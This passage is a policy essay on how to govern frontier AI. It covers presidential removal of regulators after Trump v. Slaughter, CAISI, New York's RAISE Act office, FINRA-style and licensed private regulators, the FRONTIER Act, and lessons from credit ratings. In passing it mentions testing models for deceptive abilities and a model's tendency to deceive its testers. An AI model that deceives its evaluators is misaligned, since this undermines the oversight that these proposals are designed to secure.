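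In June Trump fired NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in an e-mail that gave no reason. The Senate had confirmed Hanson for another term the year before. He was the first commissioner a President had fired since the NRC was created in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. A White House spokeswoman told NPR that organisations are more effective "when leaders are rowing in the same direction" (Michigan Public, *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025). Behr's *White House fires NRC commissioner* (2025) reported speculation that the White House wanted a much stronger role in regulating the safety of new reactors, which Trump considers essential for powering AI.

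Brown and Hanson were Democrats, but Trump also dismissed a Republican member of the NTSB, Todd Inman, in March 2026. The White House accused Inman of misconduct, which he denied. Inman's departure and a new member's arrival left the board split 2–2 between the parties, and Trump could appoint a third Republican, according to Fortune (2026).

Nobody has shown that any of these dismissals changed a safety decision. Such an effect would be hard to detect because it would mostly occur among the people who stayed. A commissioner who has seen a colleague fired without explanation may approve something he would otherwise have questioned, and no record would show why.

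### What the Supreme Court decided

In March 2025 Trump also dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

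Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President alone. Officials who use that power act on the President's behalf, so he must be able to dismiss them at will. In Roberts's view, neither Congress nor the courts may make him keep people he cannot work with. Roberts treated the FTC's work as executive because the agency writes binding rules, investigates companies and decides their cases itself, and sues them for penalties.

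Sunstein's commission would write binding rules, investigate companies and penalise them, so the ruling would almost certainly cover it. If Congress protected the commissioners from removal anyway, the Court would probably strike out that protection and leave the rest of the statute in force, as it has done in earlier cases. The President would then control strong powers that legislators had agreed to give to an independent body. Legislators could guard against this with a clause under which the commission's strongest powers lapse if its members lose their protection.

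The ruling left open whether Congress can protect the members of a body that only investigates from removal. Roberts distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may simply help Congress do its work. Members of Senator Markey's proposed Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations might therefore be protected, because the board could not regulate anyone. Even the NTSB would not be a simple test case, because it also hears appeals from pilots who have lost their licences.

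### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld Federal Reserve governors' protection from dismissal without good cause. Trump had tried to dismiss one of them, Lisa Cook, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The justices voted five to four to let her stay while she challenged her dismissal. They held that the President had to give her notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. They did not decide whether he had good cause to dismiss her, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains.

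The exception for the Federal Reserve rests on history. In 1791 the first Congress set up a national bank whose directors did not answer to the President, and the Court treats the Federal Reserve as that bank's descendant. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who dissented in *Slaughter*, asked why the same reasoning should protect only agencies that influence monetary policy. She argued that Congress and past Presidents had also agreed to keep nuclear safety at a distance from party politics.

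An AI regulator has no predecessor from the 1790s. Congress could try to give the work to the Federal Reserve, which already supervises banks, but Sotomayor pointed out that the Court had not said what happens when Congress adds new functions to a body whose heads are protected from removal. Adding AI regulation might endanger the Fed's own protection, and its economists have no special knowledge of AI.

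### Answering to voters, or to the President's friends

Roberts defended the ruling on grounds of accountability. If an agency answers to the President, voters know whom to blame when it performs badly and can vote against him or his party, which they can't do if it answers to nobody in particular. He also argued that an agency insulated from the President often ends up taking direction from Congress, so independence may only change which politicians influence it.

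Tucker insists on an objective that outsiders can monitor, and no such objective exists yet for AI risk, which gives this argument some support. Even in central banking, the evidence that independence helps is weaker than economists once thought.

Suppose the commission's testers find that a new model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. The developer has just promised a large new data centre, and the President wants the model on sale before an election. He telephones the chair. If she refuses to allow the sale, he can dismiss her that evening without giving a reason and choose someone who will agree to it. Voters may never hear about the call. If they do, they can respond only at the next election, when they will also be judging his party on everything else. A President in his second term cannot run again, and the harm may not appear until he has left office.

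A President could also use the commission against a company he disliked. Sotomayor warned that agencies might punish political enemies "with one hand" and do favours for allies with the other. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, had a similar worry. He wrote that a company out of favour might survive one agency's investigation but then face a new rule from a second and a case before a third, all under the President's control. He thought electoral accountability was a good thing but could not be the only one.

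On balance, the case for letting the President remove the agency's head is stronger when the agency decides how much risk the public should accept than when it judges whether a particular model meets that standard. How much risk to accept is a political choice that voters can debate, but judging a model depends on evidence that few voters will ever see, and a President who favours one company has a reason to want a particular answer.

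### What could still restrain a President

Sunstein suggests that the President publicly promise to dismiss commissioners only for cause. Nobody could enforce the promise, but breaking it would be embarrassing, and Sunstein thinks it could still be important. It would restrain a President only as far as he cared about his reputation for keeping his word, and his successor would not have made it. Hanson's dismissal, less than a month after the White House gave an assurance that the NRC orders would not remove any commissioner, isn't encouraging. The assurance was literally true, since the orders had not removed him, so any new promise would need careful wording.

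Congress has firmer options. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) sets out several of them. The Senate can refuse to confirm a replacement. Congress can require a quorum, a minimum number of members who must be present for the commission to act. It can also require more than a simple majority for a decision, so that at least one member from outside the President's party has to agree.

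The effect of such a voting rule depends on whether it counts all seats or only the members in office. Suppose developers need a licence to release a frontier model, four of the five commissioners must vote to grant it, and no more than three may belong to the President's party. The three from his party support a company he favours, and the other two oppose it. If the President dismisses those two, he is still one vote short and has to find someone from outside his party whom the Senate will confirm. If the law instead required four-fifths of the members in office, the remaining three could grant the licence on their own.

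A four-vote rule would help developers if they could release any model unless four commissioners objected. The President could then prevent the commission from blocking any release by dismissing two members and leaving their seats empty. The rule therefore makes sense for approving a model but not for blocking one. Congress could let two or three members pause a release for a month, so that the commission could still act in an emergency.

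Congress can also influence the commission through its budget. Funding it with fees from AI companies, which Sunstein mentions without endorsing, would free it from the annual budget vote but would not protect its members' jobs. Others have proposed an industry-funded private regulator under government supervision, which would raise different problems. Congress could also grant the commission's powers for only five years at a time. Gorsuch points out that a President will probably veto any attempt to take powers back, so Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers. If the powers expired, the President would have to ask Congress to renew them.

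Congress would also need to hear from the commission directly. The NTSB must send Congress its budget request when it sends it to the White House, so members can see what the administration later cut. Congress could apply the same rule to the AI commission, and could also require the commission to publish its staff's test results before the commissioners voted on a model. The President could still get the model approved, but the public would be able to see the test results first.

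The agency's staff would also need some protection. Gorsuch notes that the administration has weakened job security for tens of thousands more federal posts by classifying them as involved in policy. Gillian Metzger of Columbia University told the ABA Journal that the ruling's language could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. If she is right, an engineer who fails a model in testing could be as easy to dismiss as a commissioner.

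Inspectors general, such as the one who investigated the NRC over Davis-Besse, have some legal protection. The President must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before dismissing one. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 without doing so. That September a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate them.

Courts may be the strongest check left. A federal agency must give reasons that fit the evidence before it, and judges can overturn its decision if it does not. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected as contrived the Commerce Department's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. A commission that approved a model against its own testers' advice would have to give a convincing explanation. But somebody has to sue first. A company denied a licence would do so at once, while a member of the public would struggle to show that a model's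 approval had harmed them personally. The same imbalance applies to legal challenges against the EU AI Office.

Gorsuch also wants courts to stop Congress from handing its lawmaking power to agencies. If other justices agreed with him, the Court could strike down a statute that told the commission only to make AI safe. Congress would then have to say more about how much risk was acceptable, which Tucker would want anyway.

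### The federal duty to explain missed goals

Most federal agencies already have to explain missed goals, whoever appoints their heads. Under section 1116 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code, an agency must publish its results each year and compare them with the goals in its performance plan. If it misses a goal, it must explain why and give a plan and schedule for meeting it. If the goal has turned out to be impractical, the agency must say why and recommend what to do instead.

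The consequences grow if OMB finds that an agency is still missing its goals.

| Consecutive years of missed goals | What must happen |
|---|---|
| One | The agency sends OMB an improvement plan with measurable milestones and puts a senior official in charge of each missed goal |
| Two | The agency tells Congress what the administration will do, including any changes it wants in the law |
| Three | OMB sends Congress recommendations, which may include cutting or ending the programme |

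On paper, this is tougher than the Bank of England's open letter, because the third explanation has to go further than the first. But each agency chooses its own goals, and OMB, which works for the President, decides whether it has met them. An AI commission could set a goal of holding 12 meetings with developers and, once it had held them, would have nothing to explain. Campaigners also could not go to court as they did over Britain's climate plans, because Congress barred outsiders from suing to enforce the original law, the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993.

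Researchers have looked mainly at whether managers use performance information. In *Does Involvement in Performance Management Routines Encourage Performance Information Use?* (2012), Donald Moynihan and Stéphane Lavertu analysed surveys of federal managers from 2000 and 2007. Managers who were more involved in the reporting used the data to refine their measures and goals, but were generally no more likely than others to use it to make decisions, so such a system can improve an agency's reports without improving its work.

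Congress revised the law in 2010 to require senior officials to review progress on their main priorities every quarter. Moynihan and Alexander Kroll's *Performance Management Routines That Work?* (2016) was more encouraging than the earlier study, finding that managers who took part in the new routines reported using performance data more. Both studies relied on managers' accounts of their own behaviour, and neither isolated the effect of having to explain a missed goal. Still, the difference suggests that a published explanation does little unless somebody with authority regularly discusses it with the people responsible.

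Congress could make the duty more useful for an AI commission by choosing one or two of the goals itself, such as the share of the most capable models whose safeguards withstand attacks by experts. A House or Senate committee could then question the chair about the explanation every year. The GAO, the federal government's auditor, could check the figures so that the assessment of the commission's performance did not depend on OMB's verdict.

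### What Washington has instead

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, is currently the main federal body that tests frontier models. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute without an act of Congress. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to their models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025 and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, so it has a promotional role as well as a testing one.

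CAISI's testing is voluntary and, like Britain's AISI, CAISI cannot stop a company from releasing a model that does badly. The President's power to dismiss its leaders therefore matters mainly for what it investigates and publishes. A director who wanted to keep his job might hesitate to publish bad results about a company the President had recently praised.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. According to NDTV Profit, Trump called it "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court. An external auditor could tell a company's board about problems that its managers had missed, but nobody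 outside the company could tell whether the board had acted on the findings unless they also reached the public or a regulator.

Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. Gizmodo reported that on 4 October he picked Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton once ran a regulator, as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission. But only Congress can grant him the power to fine developers or license models. Without it, he would have to rely on persuasion and on existing laws, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic's Fable 5. As intelligence director he also leads agencies that want to use powerful AI themselves, and he often briefs Congress in secret.

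This arrangement lets a few people settle a problem quickly, and voters know which President is responsible, but they have no stated standard for judging him. If Clayton asked a company to delay a model and the company refused, neither would have to tell anyone.

### New York's office

The President cannot dismiss a state official. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the largest developers of frontier AI. The Act's main duties begin on 1 January 2027. Developers must publish how they manage severe risks and must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The office must publish an annual report, which state legislators and anyone else can use to question it.

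The governor of New York still appoints the head of the department, with the state Senate's consent, so a governor who wanted to attract an AI company could pressure the office much as a President could pressure a federal commission. But companies would at least have to win over two politicians instead of one, and the President and the governor often belong to different parties.

The office does not approve models before release, and the penalties are small. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $3 million in about 80 minutes, while the EU could fine the same company $600 million. The reports may therefore influence companies more than the fines do, especially if the office names companies that reported incidents late.

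The President can still challenge the law that created the office. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override those laws with a federal statute. If Congress did so as part of a deal to create a federal commission, it would replace an office whose leaders the President cannot dismiss with a commission whose members he could.

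## Industry-funded and licensed private regulators of AI

Proposals in 2026 would have private bodies regulate frontier AI under a government agency's supervision, partly because the President can dismiss the head of a federal agency but not the directors of a private organisation. One plan is for a single industry-funded regulator. Another is for licensed firms that would compete to check AI companies' safety. Under either plan, the agency would have to judge whether the private regulator was doing its job, probably with less knowledge of AI than the people it was judging.

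### How the brokerage industry regulates itself

The first plan is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules under the supervision of a government agency, in this case the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most firms that trade securities for the public have to join FINRA. They fund it through yearly charges, fees on trades, and fees for registering and testing their staff. FINRA accounts for fines separately from its operating budget and restricts how it can use them, so it has less reason to fine firms to raise money.

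FINRA's board consists of 12 public governors, 10 industry governors and the chief executive (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with the industry. According to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), seven of the industry governors are elected: three from small firms, one from a mid-size firm and three from large firms. The board appoints the other three industry governors and all the public ones from a list drawn up by its nominating committee. Despite its public majority, the board re-elected an industry executive, Scott Curtis of the brokerage firm Raymond James, as chair in July 2026, according to Randall (2026) in *FINRA reelects Curtis as chair, adds small-firm voice in Gettenberg*.

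When FINRA wants to change a rule, it files the proposal with the SEC, which publishes it, invites comments and then approves or rejects it. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules itself, though it rarely does. The process can be slow. In September 2026, the SEC approved a rule on brokers' outside business about eight months after FINRA proposed it (WilmerHale, *SEC Approves FINRA's New "Outside Activities" Rule*, 2026). Changes to fees are quicker. One took effect as soon as the SEC received it (SEC, 2026), although the SEC can suspend such changes afterwards.

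FINRA can fine or suspend a broker, or expel his firm. A broker who disagrees can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Some brokers think this route is unfair because a private body judges the case first. In October 2026, one of them asked the Supreme Court to hear his challenge to FINRA's in-house fines (Corso, 2026, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*).

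### How outsiders caught FINRA's predecessor

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded on it. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz studied 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. Prices then moved in eighths of a dollar, but dealers in 70 of the stocks hardly ever quoted odd eighths. A dealer who quotes only even eighths has a gap of at least 25 cents, rather than 12.5 cents, between buying and selling prices. That could cost an investor who bought and later sold 1,000 shares an extra $125.

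After an investigation, the SEC found in August 1996 that NASD had failed to oversee the market adequately and that dealers had undue influence over its regulatory work. It imposed 14 undertakings on NASD, including substantial public representation in its governance, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026).

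NASD was closer to the dealers than anyone, yet two academics exposed the pattern using recorded prices. An AI regulator's test results would not be public as those prices were unless the law required it to publish them, so outsiders would be much less likely to catch a similar failure.

FINRA now wants to undo part of the 1996 settlement. Bureaucracy Times reports that on 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two seats, and to let governors serve nine consecutive years instead of six. FINRA argues that selling Nasdaq in 2006 removed the main conflict of interest, and that professional staff now decide whom to punish. The first point is fair, but FINRA still regulates the firms that fund it. Anyone copying FINRA for AI should put the public majority in a statute, because a regulator can ask to loosen its governance rules once people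 have forgotten the scandal that led to them.

### The AI version in 2026

Thomas, who has done legal research on AI governance, proposed an AI version of FINRA in April 2026. Google published a similar framework in June. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body with a board of independent technical experts. He told Axios he wanted it working before the end of the year. Under Google's proposal, companies would submit their models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Submission would be voluntary at first and later required to sell the model in the United States.

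Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The article, reprinted by Claims Journal, said the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan and President Trump had not yet seen it. It was unclear who would pay for the regulator, or what the SEC, which exists to protect investors, would do about AI companies.

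The heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX praised Hassabis's plan. They had a practical reason to, since a standing regulator would be more predictable than export controls like those on Anthropic's models. But their support also fits Stigler's theory that industries seek regulation for their own benefit. Bessent himself warned a House committee that "we can't let these large labs have regulatory capture," according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

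By early December 2026 nobody had set up such a body, and the companies' September accord with Trump was still voluntary.

### Two sets of design advice

Thomas would make membership compulsory for any American developer with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ operations. The supervisor would be a new agency in the Commerce Department, built around the government's existing AI testing centre, CAISI. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, and only the board could remove its members. Thomas thinks this would restore some of the independence that federal agencies have lost to the President. The President would still control the supervisor, which could veto new governors and write its own rules. Thomas therefore wants the law to limit the subjects those rules may cover and let courts settle disputes.

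The easiest thing for a self-regulator to do is write one set of rules and then stop. To prevent this, Thomas would let the supervisor demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and impose its own rule if the response was inadequate. The supervisor could also punish the self-regulator for failing to enforce its rules.

Thomas suggests that a new independent governor should need majority support from the industry governors as well as from the sitting independent ones. He wants governors whom the industry respects, but this rule seems unwise because it would give companies a veto over every person appointed to outvote them.

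Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, worry more about money. They would separate three jobs that FINRA-style plans tend to combine:

- writing the standards, which no AI company's money should support;
- building shared testing tools, which the industry could fund;
- evaluating the models, which institutions with a record of serving the public should do.

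Thomas would instead fund the whole regulator through a levy on companies that sell computing power, with upper and lower limits set in the statute. Because the levy would be compulsory, no developer could threaten to withhold it. He would use some of the money to pay engineers about $1 million a year, which Congress does not let the civil service do.

Nguyen and colleagues are more convincing on access, which outside testers now get only when the company agrees, one release at a time. They would tie each company's funding to access in multi-year agreements that also cover models used only inside the company, so that it could not quietly withdraw either the funding or the access. They also want the regulator to certify a company's continuing process for monitoring its models, because a certificate for one version of a model soon goes out of date.

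### Too loose or too tight

An essay from the Cato Institute argues that a FINRA for AI would struggle to be both fast and accountable. Close government supervision would bring the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid, while loose supervision would let a private body exercise public power without answering to the public.

The history of securities regulation supports this. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, said the exchanges would lead and the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". Self-regulation proved inadequate, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to approve, change and add to the exchanges' rules. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded at a preliminary stage that FINRA, a private regulator, probably could not use its fast procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed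 the case. Expulsion can end a brokerage firm's business, and Congress cannot give a private body that kind of power without government oversight. A decision to block an AI model could be worth billions of dollars, so judges would probably want at least as much government review.

Close supervision could be too slow. At the rate Britain's AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models could complete would have more than tripled in the eight months the SEC spent on the rule on outside business. But a supervisor does not have to review every decision before it takes effect. New tests could take effect when the regulator filed them, as FINRA's fees do, and the supervisor could suspend a bad one. A decision to keep a model off the market could wait for a quick review by the government.

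Cato's essay favours a similar division but goes further. It proposes several "mini-FINRAs", each under an agency that already knows the subject and could therefore judge the private body more competently. The one for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the one for biological risks to the health department. CAISI would set the minimum standard for all of them. However, a frontier model is one product with many abilities, and no existing department is obviously responsible for a model's tendency to deceive its testers. CAISI would probably have to handle the problems that fit no other agency.

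### Markets for regulation

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed a system with several private regulators instead of one.

1. The government decides what outcomes it wants.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods will achieve those outcomes.
3. Each AI company must hire a licensed regulator but may choose which one.
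4. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator that falls short.

Competition should lead the regulators to find cheaper and better methods, because companies will prefer the regulator that costs them least. The fourth step is meant to stop regulators from competing by being lenient, and it works only if the government can measure the outcomes.

Driverless cars would suit the system well. Suppose the government allows one death per 100 million miles, and two private regulators each oversee cars that drive a billion miles a year. If one regulator does its job well, the cars it oversees would kill about 10 people a year. If the other is three times too lax, the cars it oversees would kill about 30, and officials would see the difference within a year.

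Licensed private regulation would suit frontier AI badly, because catastrophes are so rare that a lax regulator could easily keep a clean record and its licence for years. AI companies would know exactly which regulator was cheaper and quicker, so competition would tend to favour the lax one.

California legislators adapted the idea in SB 813. Under its 2025 version, the state's attorney general would choose private organisations to certify AI models, for three years at a time. Each organisation would have to submit a plan, show that it was independent of the AI industry and report to the legislature every year. The attorney general could withdraw an organisation's status if its plan proved misleading, its methods became obsolete or a model it had certified did significant harm. Certification would be voluntary, but courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care.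 That presumption could make lawsuits a weaker check on developers, because accident victims would have to rebut it.

A second California bill, AB 1405, covered AI auditors in general. Its 2025 version required them to enrol with a state agency and pay a fee before carrying out legally required audits, and it let the public report misconduct. People can use a register of this kind to identify auditors but not to judge their quality.

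### Licensed verifiers in Congress

The same idea reached Congress in June 2026 in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft provided for licensed "independent verification organizations" to audit frontier developers and assess their safeguards. They later moved these provisions into a separate bill, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced on 23 July, divides the work into two parts.

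| | Yearly compliance audit | Assessment by a licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending in three years | Revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending in three years |
| What it examines | Whether the developer follows its own published safety framework | Whether the framework and safeguards are good enough |
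| Who hires the assessor | The developer | The developer |
| Who licenses the assessor | Nobody, though it must show that it is competent | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| What disqualifies it | A financial interest by either side in the other | Lack of independence from the AI industry |

Developers must publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new model's abilities and risks. They may remove sensitive material from these model reports. The verifiers send their own reports to the Under Secretary through a secure system. The penalty for breaking these reporting rules is up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

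The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if its plan was misleading, it has lost its independence, its methods are obsolete or the models it verified turn out not to be safe enough. In the last case, the verifier can keep its licence by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a useful incentive to report problems they suspect.

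The bill's weakness is its definition of "safe enough", which a model meets if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. Suppose one verifier estimates that a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing 10,000 deaths, an expected loss of 100 lives, but would save 200 lives through medical research. It could accept the model. Another verifier could put the chance of disaster at 5 per cent, an expected loss of 500 lives, and reject it. The Under Secretary would have no reliable figure to show that either was wrong, and so might find it hard to take away a licence.

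It is also unclear how much the government could do with an adverse assessment. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes licensed verification, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for doing little to set up the Under Secretary's office, which would have to write most of the detailed rules. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, who would therefore have little independence from the administration.

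The bill has made little progress. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that it was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Trahan's office said the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. After the Democrats' victory in November, Trahan began rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, according to Politico's reporting, as summarised by Lau and colleagues. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Another Democrat, Josh Gottheimer, wants the government to review the most advanced models itself and says that private audits are not enough, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* (Amuse on X).

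### What happened when issuers paid for credit ratings

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would hire its own verifier. Credit-rating agencies worked much the same way before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that packaged mortgages into securities paid an agency such as Moody's or Standard & Poor's to rate the securities. Many investors could hold only highly rated securities, so the banks needed a good rating from some agency.

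The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, set up by Congress, found that Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. It later downgraded 83 per cent of them. Fraud and a national fall in house prices contributed, so the way banks paid for ratings cannot explain the whole failure. John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang (2012) found more direct evidence of bias. They studied 916 complex securities and found that a leading agency had often departed from its own model in ways that let banks label more of a security triple-A. The securities with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades.

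Competition among rating agencies did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) studied corporate bond ratings as a third agency, Fitch, gained business from the two larger ones. Where Fitch had more of the market, the other agencies' ratings were higher and predicted defaults less well. This finding casts doubt on the case for regulatory markets, whose supporters expect competition to improve the assessors' work.

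Even honest assessors can mislead the public if the client chooses among their results. Suppose a model is too dangerous to release, but testing is so uncertain that each verifier has a 30 per cent chance of passing it by mistake. If the developer can consult three verifiers and show the government only the best result, its chance of approval rises from 30 per cent to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp (2009) analysed the same practice in credit ratings and concluded that it matters most for complicated products, because assessors disagree about them more. A simple remedy would be to require developers to tell the government whenever they hire a verifier, and verifiers to submit every result.

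The same agencies rated ordinary company bonds more reliably, although the issuers paid for those ratings too. The agencies had decades of data on defaults and thousands of clients, so losing one client mattered little. Frontier AI is more like the mortgage business. Few companies have spent $10 billion on AI in three years, and a verifier with five of them as clients could lose a fifth of its income by failing one company's model. The bill's ban on financial interests would not remove this pressure, because the verifier's main financial interest is in being hired again the next year.

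An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests a better arrangement. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, chosen at random, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories polluted less.

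Congress could do the same for AI by having the Under Secretary assign verifiers, pay them from a levy and order a second team to repeat a sample of the tests. Repeating a test would show whether the first team had reported its findings honestly, though it would not prove that the model was safe. Developers could no longer choose their verifier, which would remove much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark wanted. Verifiers could still compete for assignments based on how well their results held up in repeat tests.

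After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told the SEC to study a similar scheme, in which a public board would assign a rating agency to each new mortgage-backed security. The SEC published its study in 2012 but has never adopted the scheme, so issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate their securities.
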